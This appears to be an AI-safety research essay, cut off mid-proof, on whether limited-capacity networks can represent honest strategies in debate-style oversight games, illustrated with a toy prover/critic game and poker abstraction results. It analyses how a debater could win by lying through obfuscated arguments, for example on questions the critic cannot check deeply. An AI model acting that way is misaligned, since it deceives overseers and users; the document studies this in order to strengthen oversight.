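# Whether Limited-Capacity Networks Can Represent Honest Strategies in Debate and Other Oversight Games

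## Debate games, honest strategies and policy classes

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer in front of a judge who knows less, or can compute less, than they do. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that debater at the other's expense. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that debaters trained this way would tell the truth, because a lie gives the opponent something to attack.

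Debate is an oversight game, in which the players are AI systems and a weaker judge determines their rewards. The rules of such games are designed so that honest play wins. Most proofs about these games assume that the players can carry out the honest strategy, but a neural network's size limits which strategies it can carry out. If the honest strategy is too large for the network, those proofs don't show what training will produce instead.

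### How a debate runs

Both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." After training, a user can skip the argument and take the opening answer.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds better because it is warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters chose to dispute, not all the considerations for and against every destination.

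The 2018 paper uses the board game Go to explain why one line of argument should be enough. An amateur can't evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end, and a single game between strong players is evidence about which opening moves were good. This inference depends on the players being strong, since a game between two beginners provides very little evidence about the opening.

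### The PSPACE result and what optimal play demands

Irving and colleagues formalized debate by replacing the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If Alice makes one statement *x* and Bob replies with *y*, Alice can force a win exactly when some *x* convinces the judge whatever *y* Bob picks. Each further pair of turns adds another "for some statement" and "for every reply" to this condition. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the question's length, these nested conditions can express every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for which *optimal play* in the debate gives the right answer.

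Their example of counting primes shows how the debaters and the judge divide the work. Alice and Bob debate how many primes lie below an *n*-bit number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that range in the same way, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. For a 200-bit number, this takes about 200 rounds, and the judge only needs to do arithmetic and one primality test.

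Alice, by contrast, has to know the exact count for every range Bob might choose, and Bob has to know which half contains the error. The fastest counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite needs roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, which for 200 bits is 2^100, or about 10^30. Debaters that cannot do this much computation have to guess. Alice's opening count is then almost certainly wrong, Bob has no reliable way to find the faulty half, and the verdict may carry little information about the total.

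The theorem therefore concerns players with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called their complexity results "analogies only", meant to show that the judge need not be the bottleneck, which leaves the capacity of the models and our ability to train them. In OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), Amodei and Irving added that nothing guarantees that debate will arrive at optimal play or correct statements. Some later theory reduces the judge's work further. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a number of judge queries logarithmic in the question's length is enough. This saves human time, but it does not help a debater that lacks the capacity for the computation its argument requires, such as counting primes.

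### Policies, policy classes and equilibrium

A policy is a rule that determines what a player says next, given any question and everything said so far in the debate. A neural network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine its policy. The network's policy class is the set of all policies that some setting of its weights can produce. Its capacity is the size of this class, which depends on how many weights the network has, how deep it is, and how many computing steps it takes per answer. A policy is representable if it is in the class, whether or not training would find it.

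*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) includes policy classes in its definition of a debate game. One player picks a policy *A* from a set 𝒜 and the other picks *B* from a set ℬ. The paper's example is sets of language models "of given architecture and size". A question *x* is drawn from a distribution, the two policies debate it, and the rules give a payoff of *V* to the first player and −*V* to the second. The game is therefore zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. The players care about the average payoff over questions, *u*(*A*, *B*).

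A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, *A*\* and *B*\*, from which neither player gains by switching alone:

*u*(*A*, *B*\*) ≤ *u*(*A*\*, *B*\*) ≤ *u*(*A*\*, *B*), for every *A* in 𝒜 and every *B* in ℬ.

The condition "every *A* in 𝒜" causes a problem because it depends on which policies 𝒜 contains. If 𝒜 and ℬ contain every possible policy, the players are in the full game, and the argument about optimal play applies. But if 𝒜 contains only the policies one network can represent, it may not include the honest policy, and the inequalities can hold at a quite different pair (a restricted equilibrium).

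Training changes a debater's weights, and the debater uses the same weights in every debate, so training doesn't optimize each statement separately. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) make this point in a footnote to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a draft of the argument that a developer might give for a system's safety. The equilibrium they need is over model weights or policies, and the players reach it when neither can raise its expected payoff by changing its policy.

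Suppose a network has enough capacity to learn to defend true answers in chemistry or in law, but not in both. It could have learned an honest strategy for any single debate, but no setting of its weights plays honestly in all of them. If nine questions in ten are about chemistry, the best available policy may well be honest about chemistry and bluff about law, since it would lose at most a tenth of its debates by bluffing. An argument that honesty is optimal on each question separately therefore doesn't show that the best policy the network can represent is honest on every question.

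Stronger guarantees for debate do not remove the problem of limited capacity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debaters at equilibrium answer correctly on all but a small fraction of questions, provided that the problems meet certain conditions. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, improve on this with a protocol in which honest and correct play is a dominant strategy on each question, so it is best whatever the opponent does. They argue that such equilibria are easier to train for, which seems right. But the guarantee assumes a player who can carry out the honest strategy, and a network without the capacity to do so on every question must still fail on some.

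Debaters see everything that either side has said, but Irving and colleagues noted that debate between limited-capacity models can still act like a game of imperfect information. A player that cannot work out what follows from a position is in much the same situation as one that cannot see the whole position. They suggested letting each debater read the other's activations, the intermediate numbers that a network computes in producing its output. This should make deliberate lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute", since a debater that can see the lie may still lack the capacity to show the judge what is wrong with it.

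### Three ways for honest play to fail

When training produces a debater that argues for false answers, its policy class may not contain the honest policy. In that case, fixing the problem takes a different network or an easier game, not longer training or a better judge. In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried about a version of this problem, that playing the debate game might require more capacity than knowing the answer. They also gave reasons for hope, including that inventing objections to one's own view is a good way to think, so a strong model might do it anyway. Both the worry and the reasons for hope were conjectures at the time.

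Training may also fail to find the honest policy even if the class contains it. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it, and that the theory of debate has largely ignored this problem. Irving and colleagues had earlier described one way training could fail. Both debaters become honest and, with no lies to expose, forget how to expose them. One debater then starts lying again and wins for a while.

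In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model on questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. One copy, the prover, broke claims into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gave each subclaim a probability of being true. The players ended up exploiting weaknesses in the estimator or settling into uninformative play. Guan and Hou blame the optimization and say the failure is not merely a matter of scale. They may be right, but they base this diagnosis on matching the failures they saw to broken assumptions in the theory. They would need a separate argument to show that a model this small can represent an honest policy.

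Finally, the judge may fail to reward the honest policy even if training finds it. The experiment in the 2018 paper largely isolates this case. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognize a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. The debaters were not neural networks. They chose each move by a search with 10,000 simulated continuations and full access to the judge, so limits on what a trained network can represent played no part in the 11.1% of games that the liar won. In many of those games, the liar falsely claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so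 the honest debater could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

Even rare errors by the judge can greatly increase the number of mistakes a learner makes. Lechner and colleagues prove that for every constant *d* greater than 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes *d* mistakes with a faultless judge, but on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes when the judge errs in *k* rounds. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the true answer after each guess, *k* corrupted answers add only about *k* mistakes in the long run.

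These failures can look identical from the outside. Buhl and colleagues distinguish them by requiring separate evidence that an efficient pair of equilibrium policies exists, that training has reached it, and that the game rewards correct answers at that equilibrium. Whether a limited network can represent an honest strategy bears only on the first claim.

### Error and dishonesty

A debater that argues for a false answer is dishonest if it knows the true answer but argues for the false one because that wins more often. If it cannot work out the true answer, it is merely mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, similarly defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and wants the listener to accept, and inaccuracy as believing something false. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also distinguishes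 dishonesty from incompetence, but cautions that researchers can determine what a system internally "believes" only in some cases.

A player follows an honest strategy when it gives the answer it has the best reason to think true and supports that answer only with steps it believes are true. An honest player can still lose or be mistaken.

Too little capacity can lead to errors or to lies that win the debate. Suppose the question is whether a very large composite number is prime. A network that cannot tell, and answers "prime", has made an error. Another network might be able to run a fast test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors. If it still claims that the number is prime and challenges its opponent to locate a factor, the opponent can't (an obfuscated argument), and the lie may win. The second case is more worrying for oversight because the network has enough capacity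 to determine the truth, but its opponent does not have enough to defend it.

The line isn't always this sharp. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) discusses the objection that if honesty only means saying what one believes, a system that benefits from a falsehood has an incentive to believe it. The paper responds with a more demanding definition of honesty. The objection has some force for debaters, because training adjusts whatever raises the reward, which could include a debater's beliefs as well as its statements. A small network might need less capacity to store one convenient account of a subject than to store both a true account and a false one.

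Much of the formal work treats honesty as correctness. Buhl and colleagues define it as outputting correct answers, and the equilibrium theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues bounds the probability that the debater's answer is correct. Correctness is easier to formalize, but when no available policy can answer a question correctly, the equilibrium theorem doesn't guarantee that the debater will give even its honest best guess.

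The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where Buhl and colleagues did their work, treats a separate definition of honesty as an open problem. Its list of research questions, *Computational Complexity Theory*, tentatively proposes one based on the long computation behind an answer, which may have run correctly or gone wrong somewhere. Roughly, the answer counts as honest if no short procedure, even one that can call on the debaters' own abilities, can tell the correct runs from the incorrect ones much better than a coin flip could, so the debaters had no quick way to notice any errors that remain.

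This standard depends on the policy class. A small network could meet it despite a mistake that would count as dishonest in a larger one, which should make honesty easier to represent than correctness. Even so, the class might not contain an honest strategy. A short procedure that queries a network many times computes more than the network does in one pass, so a debater could fail the standard because of mistakes it would catch only by questioning itself repeatedly.

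## A small debate game in which the honest argument does not fit

Game theory usually assumes that players can carry out any strategy the rules allow. Robots often can't. A soccer robot with poor traction can't accelerate as hard as the best play requires, and a robot whose behavior depends on a few adjustable numbers can only do what those numbers can encode. Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, asked whether players with such limits still have an equilibrium. They do in some cases but not all, and their equilibrium can differ from every equilibrium of the full game.

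### Equilibria between limited players

Bowling and Veloso model a limitation as a restricted policy space, a subset of the policies that a player would have in the full game. A policy may be random, giving a probability for each action in each situation. The subset must be nonempty and compact, which here means that it contains the limit of any convergent sequence of its policies. A restricted best response is a policy that does at least as well against the other players' policies as any other policy in the player's subset. In a restricted equilibrium, every player plays a restricted best response, though a player might do better with a policy outside their subset.

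For a debater, the restricted policy space is the network's policy class. Bowling and Veloso include this kind of case in their list of limitations. Using policies that depend on far fewer parameters than there are situations makes learning faster but may exclude the optimal policy.

Several of their examples use rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The full game has one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action a third of the time. If both players can only play deterministically, there are nine possible pairs of policies, and in each pair at least one player would gain by switching, so no restricted equilibrium exists. In many learning methods, each player keeps improving its response to the others, and this process can only converge to an equilibrium. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, learns deterministic policies, so there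 are many games in which two Q-learners cannot converge.

Limiting the players' policies is less harmful when both players' classes still contain their parts of an equilibrium of the full game. Neither player can do better by switching to any other policy while the opponent's stays fixed, so neither can do better by switching within a smaller class, and the pair remains an equilibrium. Applying proofs about debate to real networks requires this fact. If honest play is an equilibrium of the full game and both networks can represent their parts of it, honest play is also an equilibrium between the networks.

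Restricting one player's strategies can create new equilibria if it rules out the old one, and it can change how the unrestricted opponent plays. Bowling and Veloso give an example in which one player of rock-paper-scissors must choose paper exactly half the time but can divide the other half freely between rock and scissors. This player does best by playing rock a third of the time and scissors a sixth of the time. Its opponent plays paper a third of the time and scissors two thirds of the time, and wins 1/6 per round on average. The opponent could still play all three moves equally often, but it would then average 0, the value of the unrestricted game.

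Bowling and Veloso ran this game with two learning programs and gave the unrestricted learner no information about its opponent's restriction. Both converged to the restricted equilibrium. In a second game, players allot regiments to two battlefields. One learner could choose where to place only two of its four regiments, and the other two were placed at random. The learners again converged, considerably faster than they had without the limit. Quick, stable convergence is therefore poor evidence that training has found the equilibrium of the full game.

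The two versions of rock-paper-scissors differ in whether the class of policies is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its own policies. The class of policies that play paper half the time is convex, but the deterministic class is not, because it contains "always rock" and "always paper" but no mixture of them. Bowling and Veloso prove that convex classes guarantee a restricted equilibrium in matrix games, where the players face a single situation and choose simultaneously. A player's average payoff in such a game is linear in its own probabilities, so any mixture of two best responses in a convex class is also a best response. The existence of an equilibrium then follows from a standard fixed-point theorem.

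Convexity does not guarantee an equilibrium when the game has several situations. In Bowling and Veloso's counterexample, the first player starts by choosing left or right. That choice nearly always determines which of two further situations follows, and there both players choose again. Each player has to use the same probabilities in every situation. The set of allowed strategies is convex, but whatever the second player does, the first player's best response is always "left every time" or "right every time", because a player who mixes will sometimes go left and then act as if it had gone right. None of the four pairs of fixed actions is an equilibrium, so the game has no equilibrium.

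A game can also lack an equilibrium when a player forgets her earlier moves. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a penalty shoot-out in which the shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, having forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices agree. In an equilibrium, neither she nor the goalkeeper could favor a side, so she would have to flip a coin each time. Her choices would then disagree half the time, and she would do better to pick one side and stick to it, but the goalkeeper could exploit that. An equilibrium does exist if she can flip one coin before the game and follow it both times. The paper also proves that deciding whether a game with forgetful players has an equilibrium is computationally hard, even if the game is zero-sum and only one of its two players forgets.

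Neural networks look more like these cases than like the convex classes of matrix games. A network uses the same weights at every turn of every debate, and one network usually can't produce the average of the behavior of two networks of the same size. Bowling and Veloso prove that an equilibrium exists in a broad family of games with many situations if a player can adjust its behavior in each situation independently, but they concede that policies with few parameters generally can't do this.

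A developer could imitate the single coin by training several networks and drawing one at random for each debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the debaters' strategy sets as finite, and every finite zero-sum game has an equilibrium if players can randomize over whole policies in this way. Theorems for neural networks address the existence of equilibria in more detail. But oversight needs more than the existence of an equilibrium, since the debaters could lie in equilibrium.

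A good payoff at equilibrium also does not guarantee true answers. Bowling and Veloso note that a restriction never benefits the restricted player in a zero-sum game, though it can in other games. Handina and Mazumdar (2024) prove in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments* that, in a large class of games where both players could gain by coordinating, some smaller model class gives the learner a better result at equilibrium. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic worse. In adversarial games, they find that performance at equilibrium tends to improve as the model class grows. Debate is adversarial, so a larger model class may help a debater win, but winning does not ensure the true answers the designer wants.

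### Three arguments and two checks

The following game is a made-up illustration of how winning and honesty come apart. A prover answers a hard question and argues for its answer, a critic checks the argument, and a judge picks the winner. The prover knows the true answer, so when it gives a false one it is lying. It can choose among three arguments:

- **F** is a full honest argument. It supports the true answer at every step and takes a lot of capacity to produce.
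- **S** is a short honest argument. It gives the same true answer but leaves gaps, which the judge often holds against it.
- **O** is an obfuscated argument for a false answer. A shallow check usually misses the flaw and a deep check usually finds it.

If the critic cannot check deeply, nobody in the debate can find the flaw in O. Real obfuscated arguments are a problem for the same reason. The table gives the prover's chance of winning, and the critic wins the rest of the time.

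| Prover's argument | Answer | Critic checks shallowly | Critic checks deeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | true | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| S | true | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| O | false | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both players may randomize over whole policies, so an equilibrium always exists. Limiting a player's capacity removes one of its options. A small prover cannot play F, and a small critic cannot use the deep check. Either player may be limited or not, which gives four versions of the game.

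| Prover can produce F | Critic can check deeply | Prover's choice at equilibrium | Prover's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | F | 0.9 |
| yes | no | F | 0.9 |
| no | yes | S | 0.6 |
| no | no | O | 0.8 |

A prover that can produce F does best by always producing it, because F wins with probability 0.9 whatever the critic does, and no other argument ever wins with probability above 0.8. The critic's capacity therefore doesn't affect the prover's honesty in this case.

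A prover without F must play either S or O. If it plays O with probability *q*, a critic that always checks deeply holds it to 0.6 − 0.4*q*, so any lying lowers what the prover can guarantee itself. The most it can guarantee is 0.6, by always playing S. The critic can hold it to 0.6 by checking deeply often enough that O does no better than S.

When the critic has no deep check either, O wins 80% of the time and S wins 60%. The prover lies on every hard question. Neither the prover nor the critic has a better strategy to switch to, so this is a restricted equilibrium.

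Buhl and colleagues require that both debaters be honest at the global equilibrium of a debate game, and that this also hold for debaters with realistic computational limits. The example meets the first requirement but not the second, so proving that a game meets the first does not prove that it meets the second.

Restoring either F or the deep check makes the prover honest again. A developer could therefore test a limited critic against a capable prover, then a limited prover against a capable critic, and see only true answers both times, because the prover lies only when both are limited.

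Giving the prover more capacity doesn't steadily make it more honest either. Suppose that O takes less capacity than F, and that the critic can only check shallowly. A small prover that can produce only S tells the truth and wins with probability 0.6. A larger one that can also produce O lies and wins with probability 0.8. One large enough for F tells the truth again and wins with probability 0.9. The win rate rises each time, in line with what Handina and Mazumdar found for adversarial games, but the prover goes from honest to dishonest and back. An experiment that compared only two sizes of prover could therefore show scale helping honesty or hurting it, depending on the sizes.

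Most theory of debate models limited players by bounding their computation. UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of research questions, leaves open whether other models of bounded rationality would change the equilibria of debate. Removing options from a table is about the crudest such model, and even this changes the equilibrium from true answers to false ones.

### Where lying starts to pay

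A real critic would probably manage a deep check on some hard questions and not on others. Let *d* be the share of hard questions that the critic checks deeply, and suppose that the prover cannot predict which ones. O then wins with probability

0.8 × (1 − *d*) + 0.2 × *d* = 0.8 − 0.6*d*,

while S still wins with probability 0.6. The two are equal when *d* is one third. Below that, a prover without F does better by lying.

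The change at one third is abrupt. If the critic checks 34% of hard questions deeply, O wins with probability 0.596 and S with probability 0.600, so the prover plays S. If the critic's capacity falls slightly and it checks only 33%, O wins with probability 0.602, and the prover switches to O on every hard question because it faces the same odds on all of them. A drop of one percentage point in deep checks therefore makes all the hard answers false. The prover's chance of winning rises only from 0.600 to 0.602, so a developer who watches win rates during training would see almost no change.

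The threshold depends on the prover not knowing which questions the critic will check deeply. Suppose the critic can check chemistry deeply but not law, and the prover can tell the two apart. The prover will then use S for chemistry and O for law. If 34% of the hard questions are about chemistry, the other 66% get false answers, even though the critic makes as many deep checks as the random critic that kept the prover honest on every question. A critic with a limited number of deep checks should therefore spread them unpredictably, but it can't include legal arguments if it lacks the knowledge to check them.

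Even a critic that could check everything deeply may not keep doing so. At a restricted equilibrium, it must check deeply often enough to deter lying. But against a prover that always plays S, the critic wins 0.4 of the time with either check, so training gives it no reason to keep checking deeply more than a third of the time. If the rate drifts below that, the prover does better with O and starts lying, and only then does the critic gain from checking deeply again. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle like this, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies.

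### Why the average looks fine

Hard questions may be rare. Suppose that they make up 5% of the total, and that on the other 95% the prover gives true answers and wins 0.9 of its debates. The overall win rates are then:

- with F, 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.900
- with S, 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.885
- with O against a shallow critic, 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.895

The prover that lies on every hard question comes within 0.005 of the ideal. The honest prover that lacks F falls short by 0.015 when it faces a critic that can check deeply. By average win rate, the dishonest pair looks like the better approximation to the full game.

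This problem doesn't depend on the particular numbers. A prover without F lies when O wins more often than S. F wins more often than either, so whichever of the two wins more also has a win rate closer to F's. A measure that compares the prover's win rate with the ideal will therefore rate the lie as better whenever the prover would choose it.

Other measures of approximation error also have problems. If we count the questions on which the prover departs from the honest policy of the full game, the prover that plays S and the prover that plays O both have an error of 5%, although the first gives a shorter argument for the true answer and the second gives a false answer. Counting only wrong answers would separate them, with an error of 0 for S and 5% for O, but someone would have to know the true answers to the hard questions. If the developer knew those in general, there would be little need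 for debate.

If hard questions make up a share *h* of the total, the dishonest prover's shortfall in win rate is 0.3*h* with S and 0.1*h* with O. Both shortfalls go to zero as *h* does, even though the prover still lies on every hard question. A theorem that bounds a network's average error can therefore hold despite this behavior, unless the bound is much smaller than the share of hard questions. The shortfall is also hard to detect in practice. Distinguishing a win rate of 0.895 from one of 0.900 by two standard errors takes roughly 15,000 debates.

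Some of the guarantees for debate are averages of this kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove one that allows wrong answers on a small fraction of questions. If that fraction were 5%, a prover that lies on 5% of questions would pass. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, another list of open problems, points out that an average-case bound allows individual errors, and asks whether an adversary could exploit the errors that remain. In the example an adversary could, because anyone who can recognize a hard question knows that the prover's answer to it is false.

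The share of hard questions can also change after training. If users ask hard questions half the time instead of 5% of the time, half of the answers will be false, even though the network hasn't changed. Debaters may cause such a shift themselves when they choose which part of an argument to dispute. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* raises this possibility for errors by human judges. People might be wrong on only a tiny fraction of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer the debate toward those questions.

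The post suggests letting the critic overrule the judge's answers on a small share of questions, so that the prover wins only with arguments that survive that many errors. This works for debaters with unlimited computing power. The result is less clear when the debaters are small circuits, which can guard only against sets of errors that have an efficient description. The post offers only a tentative intuition that something useful would remain true. That caution seems about right, given how much the F, S and O game changes when each player loses one option.

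Exploitability ranks the two provers correctly. It measures how far a policy falls short of the full game's value when it plays against the best opponent in that game. The best opponent for O is a critic that always checks deeply, which cuts the prover's overall win rate to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. Its exploitability is therefore 0.035, compared with 0.015 for the prover that plays S. But measuring exploitability requires an opponent that can check deeply, and the prover lies because the developer doesn't have one.

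### Which payoffs the result depends on

F wins with probability *f* and S wins with probability *s*. O survives a shallow check with probability *o*₁ and a deep check with probability *o*₂. The four outcomes require that *f* > *o*₁ > *s* > *o*₂.

If F won only 0.75 of the time, O would beat it against a shallow critic. A larger prover would then lie too, and only a better critic or a better judge would help. If the judge instead gave short honest arguments more credit, so that S won 0.85 of the time, a prover without F would have no reason to lie. If O instead survived deep checks 0.7 of the time, a prover without F would lie to every critic, however capable.

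The threshold for deep checks is (*o*₁ − *s*)/(*o*₁ − *o*₂). Making the deep check perfect, so that O never survives it, lowers the threshold from one third to one quarter. Raising *s* from 0.6 to 0.7 instead lowers it to one sixth. In this game, making the judge fairer to incomplete but honest arguments therefore helps more than making the deep check perfect. However, the game leaves out short dishonest arguments, and a judge who becomes more generous to short honest arguments may well become more generous to dishonest ones too.

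Honest play with S also depends on S winning equally often under both checks. A deep check might well clear honest arguments in addition to exposing false ones. Suppose S wins 70% of the time after a deep check and 60% after a shallow one. A critic trying to win then has a reason not to check honest arguments deeply. At equilibrium, it checks two sevenths of hard questions deeply and the prover lies on one seventh of them, even though the critic can check as deeply as it likes.

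Lowering the critic's payoff slightly for each deep check has a similar effect. If the reduction is equivalent to 0.03 of a win, the prover lies on 5% of hard questions, because the critic has to find some lies to make up for the reduction. Rewarding the critic separately for deep checks would remove this problem, but the game would no longer be zero-sum, and the proofs that rely on that property would need new arguments.

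A designer could also let the prover abstain. UK AISI's *Learning Theory* considers this option for oversight in general and notes that abstaining removes the model's answers to difficult questions from training. Suppose that saying "I don't know" gives the prover the same reward as a 0.85 chance of winning. A prover with F will still use F. A prover without F will abstain against a shallow critic instead of lying, since O wins with probability only 0.8. But it will also abstain against a deep critic, and the true answers it used to give with S are lost. The reward for abstaining also has to lie between 0.8 and 0.9, so the designer needs to know how often the best lie wins. But when the critic can't check deeply, the designer can't tell which of the prover's wins were lies.

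## Poker programs: when a larger strategy space gives a worse strategy

The payoffs in the F, S and O game are invented, but researchers have measured payoffs in poker. For more than twenty years, they have built poker programs whose policy classes are far too small for the game. They can calculate exactly how much a perfect opponent would win against some of these programs. In several cases, a program became easier to beat after its designers gave it a larger policy class.

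### Solving a smaller game

In two-player limit Texas hold'em, where bets have fixed sizes, a player can face about 3.19 × 10^14 different decisions. Each is an information set, meaning everything the player can see at that moment: its own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far. A strategy, which is the poker literature's word for a policy, gives the probabilities of folding, calling and raising at every one of them. As Bard, Johanson and Bowling (2014) report in *Asymmetric Abstractions for Adversarial Settings*, the largest game that anyone had then solved with the standard algorithm was about 8,000 times smaller. (A later effort essentially solved limit hold'em, using 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. No-limit hold'em is far larger.)

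Designers dealt with this by abstraction. They sorted hands that seemed alike into buckets, and the program had to play all the hands in a bucket the same way. In one abstraction, Bard and colleagues rank the 1,326 possible starting hands by a measure of strength that gives extra credit to weak hands that could become strong. They then cut the ranking into five buckets of roughly equal size, and repeat the process in each later round as new cards appear. Designers could also remove actions, for example by allowing only a few sizes of bet.

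An algorithm then finds an approximate equilibrium of the smaller game. The usual choice, counterfactual regret minimization, repeatedly plays two strategies against each other and shifts both toward the actions that would have done better. In the real game, the program plays its side of that equilibrium, looking up the bucket for each hand it holds. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, call abstraction crucial to the development of superhuman poker programs.

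An abstraction therefore defines a policy class, and the program plays its part of a restricted equilibrium. The strategy's exploitability is how far its payoff against the best opponent falls short of the full game's value *v*. It measures how well the strategy performs outside the abstraction. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player might throw rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average gain of 1/4. The game's value is 0, so the player's strategy has an exploitability of 1/4. Throwing each move a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

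### A finer view and a weaker strategy

Poker researchers long assumed that less abstraction meant stronger play. Results from the annual contest between poker programs seemed to support this, since, roughly speaking, the team that solved the largest abstract game won each year. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested the assumption in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, using a game small enough for exact calculation.

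The game was Leduc hold'em, which has a deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings. Each player gets one private card and there is a round of betting, then one shared card is revealed and there is a second round. A player whose card matches the shared card wins, and otherwise the higher card wins. Waugh and colleagues gave each player one of several views of the cards, solved the resulting game, and calculated how much the first player's strategy would lose to a perfect opponent in the full game.

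The table shows exploitability, in thousandths of a small bet per hand, for three views of the cards. A player with the full view sees every card the rules allow. A player with the middle view knows its own card but knows only whether the shared card pairs with it. A player with the coarse view has the same limit and also can't tell a jack from a queen in its own hand.

| First player's view | Opponent has full view | Opponent has middle view | Opponent has coarse view |
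|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0 | 491.0 | 348.9 |
| Middle | 55.2 | 359.9 | 401.3 |
| Coarse | 69.0 | 274.1 | 272.2 |

When both players have the coarse view, the first player's strategy loses 272.2. When both have the middle view, which also lets them tell jacks from queens, it loses 359.9, about a third more. The middle view keeps every distinction in the coarse one, so the first player could still have used its old strategy. Waugh and colleagues call such cases abstraction pathologies.

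The top row is more surprising because a player with the full view can represent a perfect strategy but doesn't always end up with one. Solving against a full-view opponent produces a perfect strategy, but solving against a middle-view opponent produces one that loses 491.0. Waugh and colleagues also tried a player that had no information about its own card until the shared card appeared. When they solved the game with this player against a full-view opponent, its strategy lost only 219.3.

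Adding bets can also make a strategy worse. In a no-limit version of the game, when both players could bet only all their remaining chips, the resulting strategy lost 238.0. The loss rose to 373.3 when both could also bet the size of the pot, then fell to 94.0 when half-pot and double-pot bets were added. A comparison of only two of these betting options could therefore suggest that more bets hurt or that they help, depending on which two were compared.

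A larger strategy space can give a worse strategy even when the solver finds the least exploitable equilibrium. A game can have many equilibria, some much less exploitable than others, and a solver returns whichever one it reaches. Waugh and colleagues therefore calculated the least exploitable equilibrium for each pair of card views. When both players had the middle view, this equilibrium lost 357.7, more than the 272.2 lost by the one the solver found in the coarser game. In other cases, the choice of equilibrium did matter. When a full-view player faced an opponent that couldn't tell queens from kings, the solver's equilibrium lost 345.7 and the least exploitable one lost 232.9.

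Leduc hold'em is tiny, but nobody designed it to produce these results, and the abstractions were the kinds competitors used in Texas hold'em. Waugh and colleagues concluded that the standard method "rests on shaky ground". That was a fair assessment of the theory, though later measurements in the full-sized game are more favorable to the method in practice.

### Playing to the opponent's limits

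A larger strategy space can't give a worse optimal strategy when there is only one decision-maker, as Kroer and Sandholm (2018) note in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games*. The larger space still contains every option in the smaller one, so its best option is at least as good. But in a game, the solver looks for a pair of strategies that are best against each other, and each is optimized against an opponent that may lack its strongest replies.

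Waugh and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. The row player picks A or B, the column player picks one of four replies, and the table entries are the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the row player does best to pick B eight ninths of the time, which guarantees an average of 5.33. If the column player has only a and b, any strategy that picks B at least five eighths of the time is an equilibrium strategy. These strategies include the perfect one, and the worst of them guarantees 3.75 against all four replies.

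Adding reply c to the column player's options makes the abstract game more like the real one. But c does best against B, so the row player shifts toward A and picks B only six elevenths of the time. Reply d, which punishes A, is still missing from the abstract game. When d is available, this strategy guarantees the row player 3.27, and its exploitability is 2.06, compared with at most 1.58 before c was added.

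Giving the row player more options can be even worse. If it has only B and the column player has only c, it plays B, which guarantees at least 5 in the full game. If it also has A, it switches to A, which earns 8 by exploiting the column player's inability to play d. In the full game the column player can play d, and A then earns nothing.

### When refinement is safe

Waugh and colleagues also proved that if the opponent has every strategy in the full game, refining the player's own abstraction never makes the player's equilibrium strategy more exploitable.

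The proof is short. Let *S* be the player's class and *T* the set of all the opponent's strategies in the full game, and let *u*(*σ*, *τ*) be the player's average winnings when it plays *σ* and the opponent plays *τ*. The amount that *σ* guarantees is

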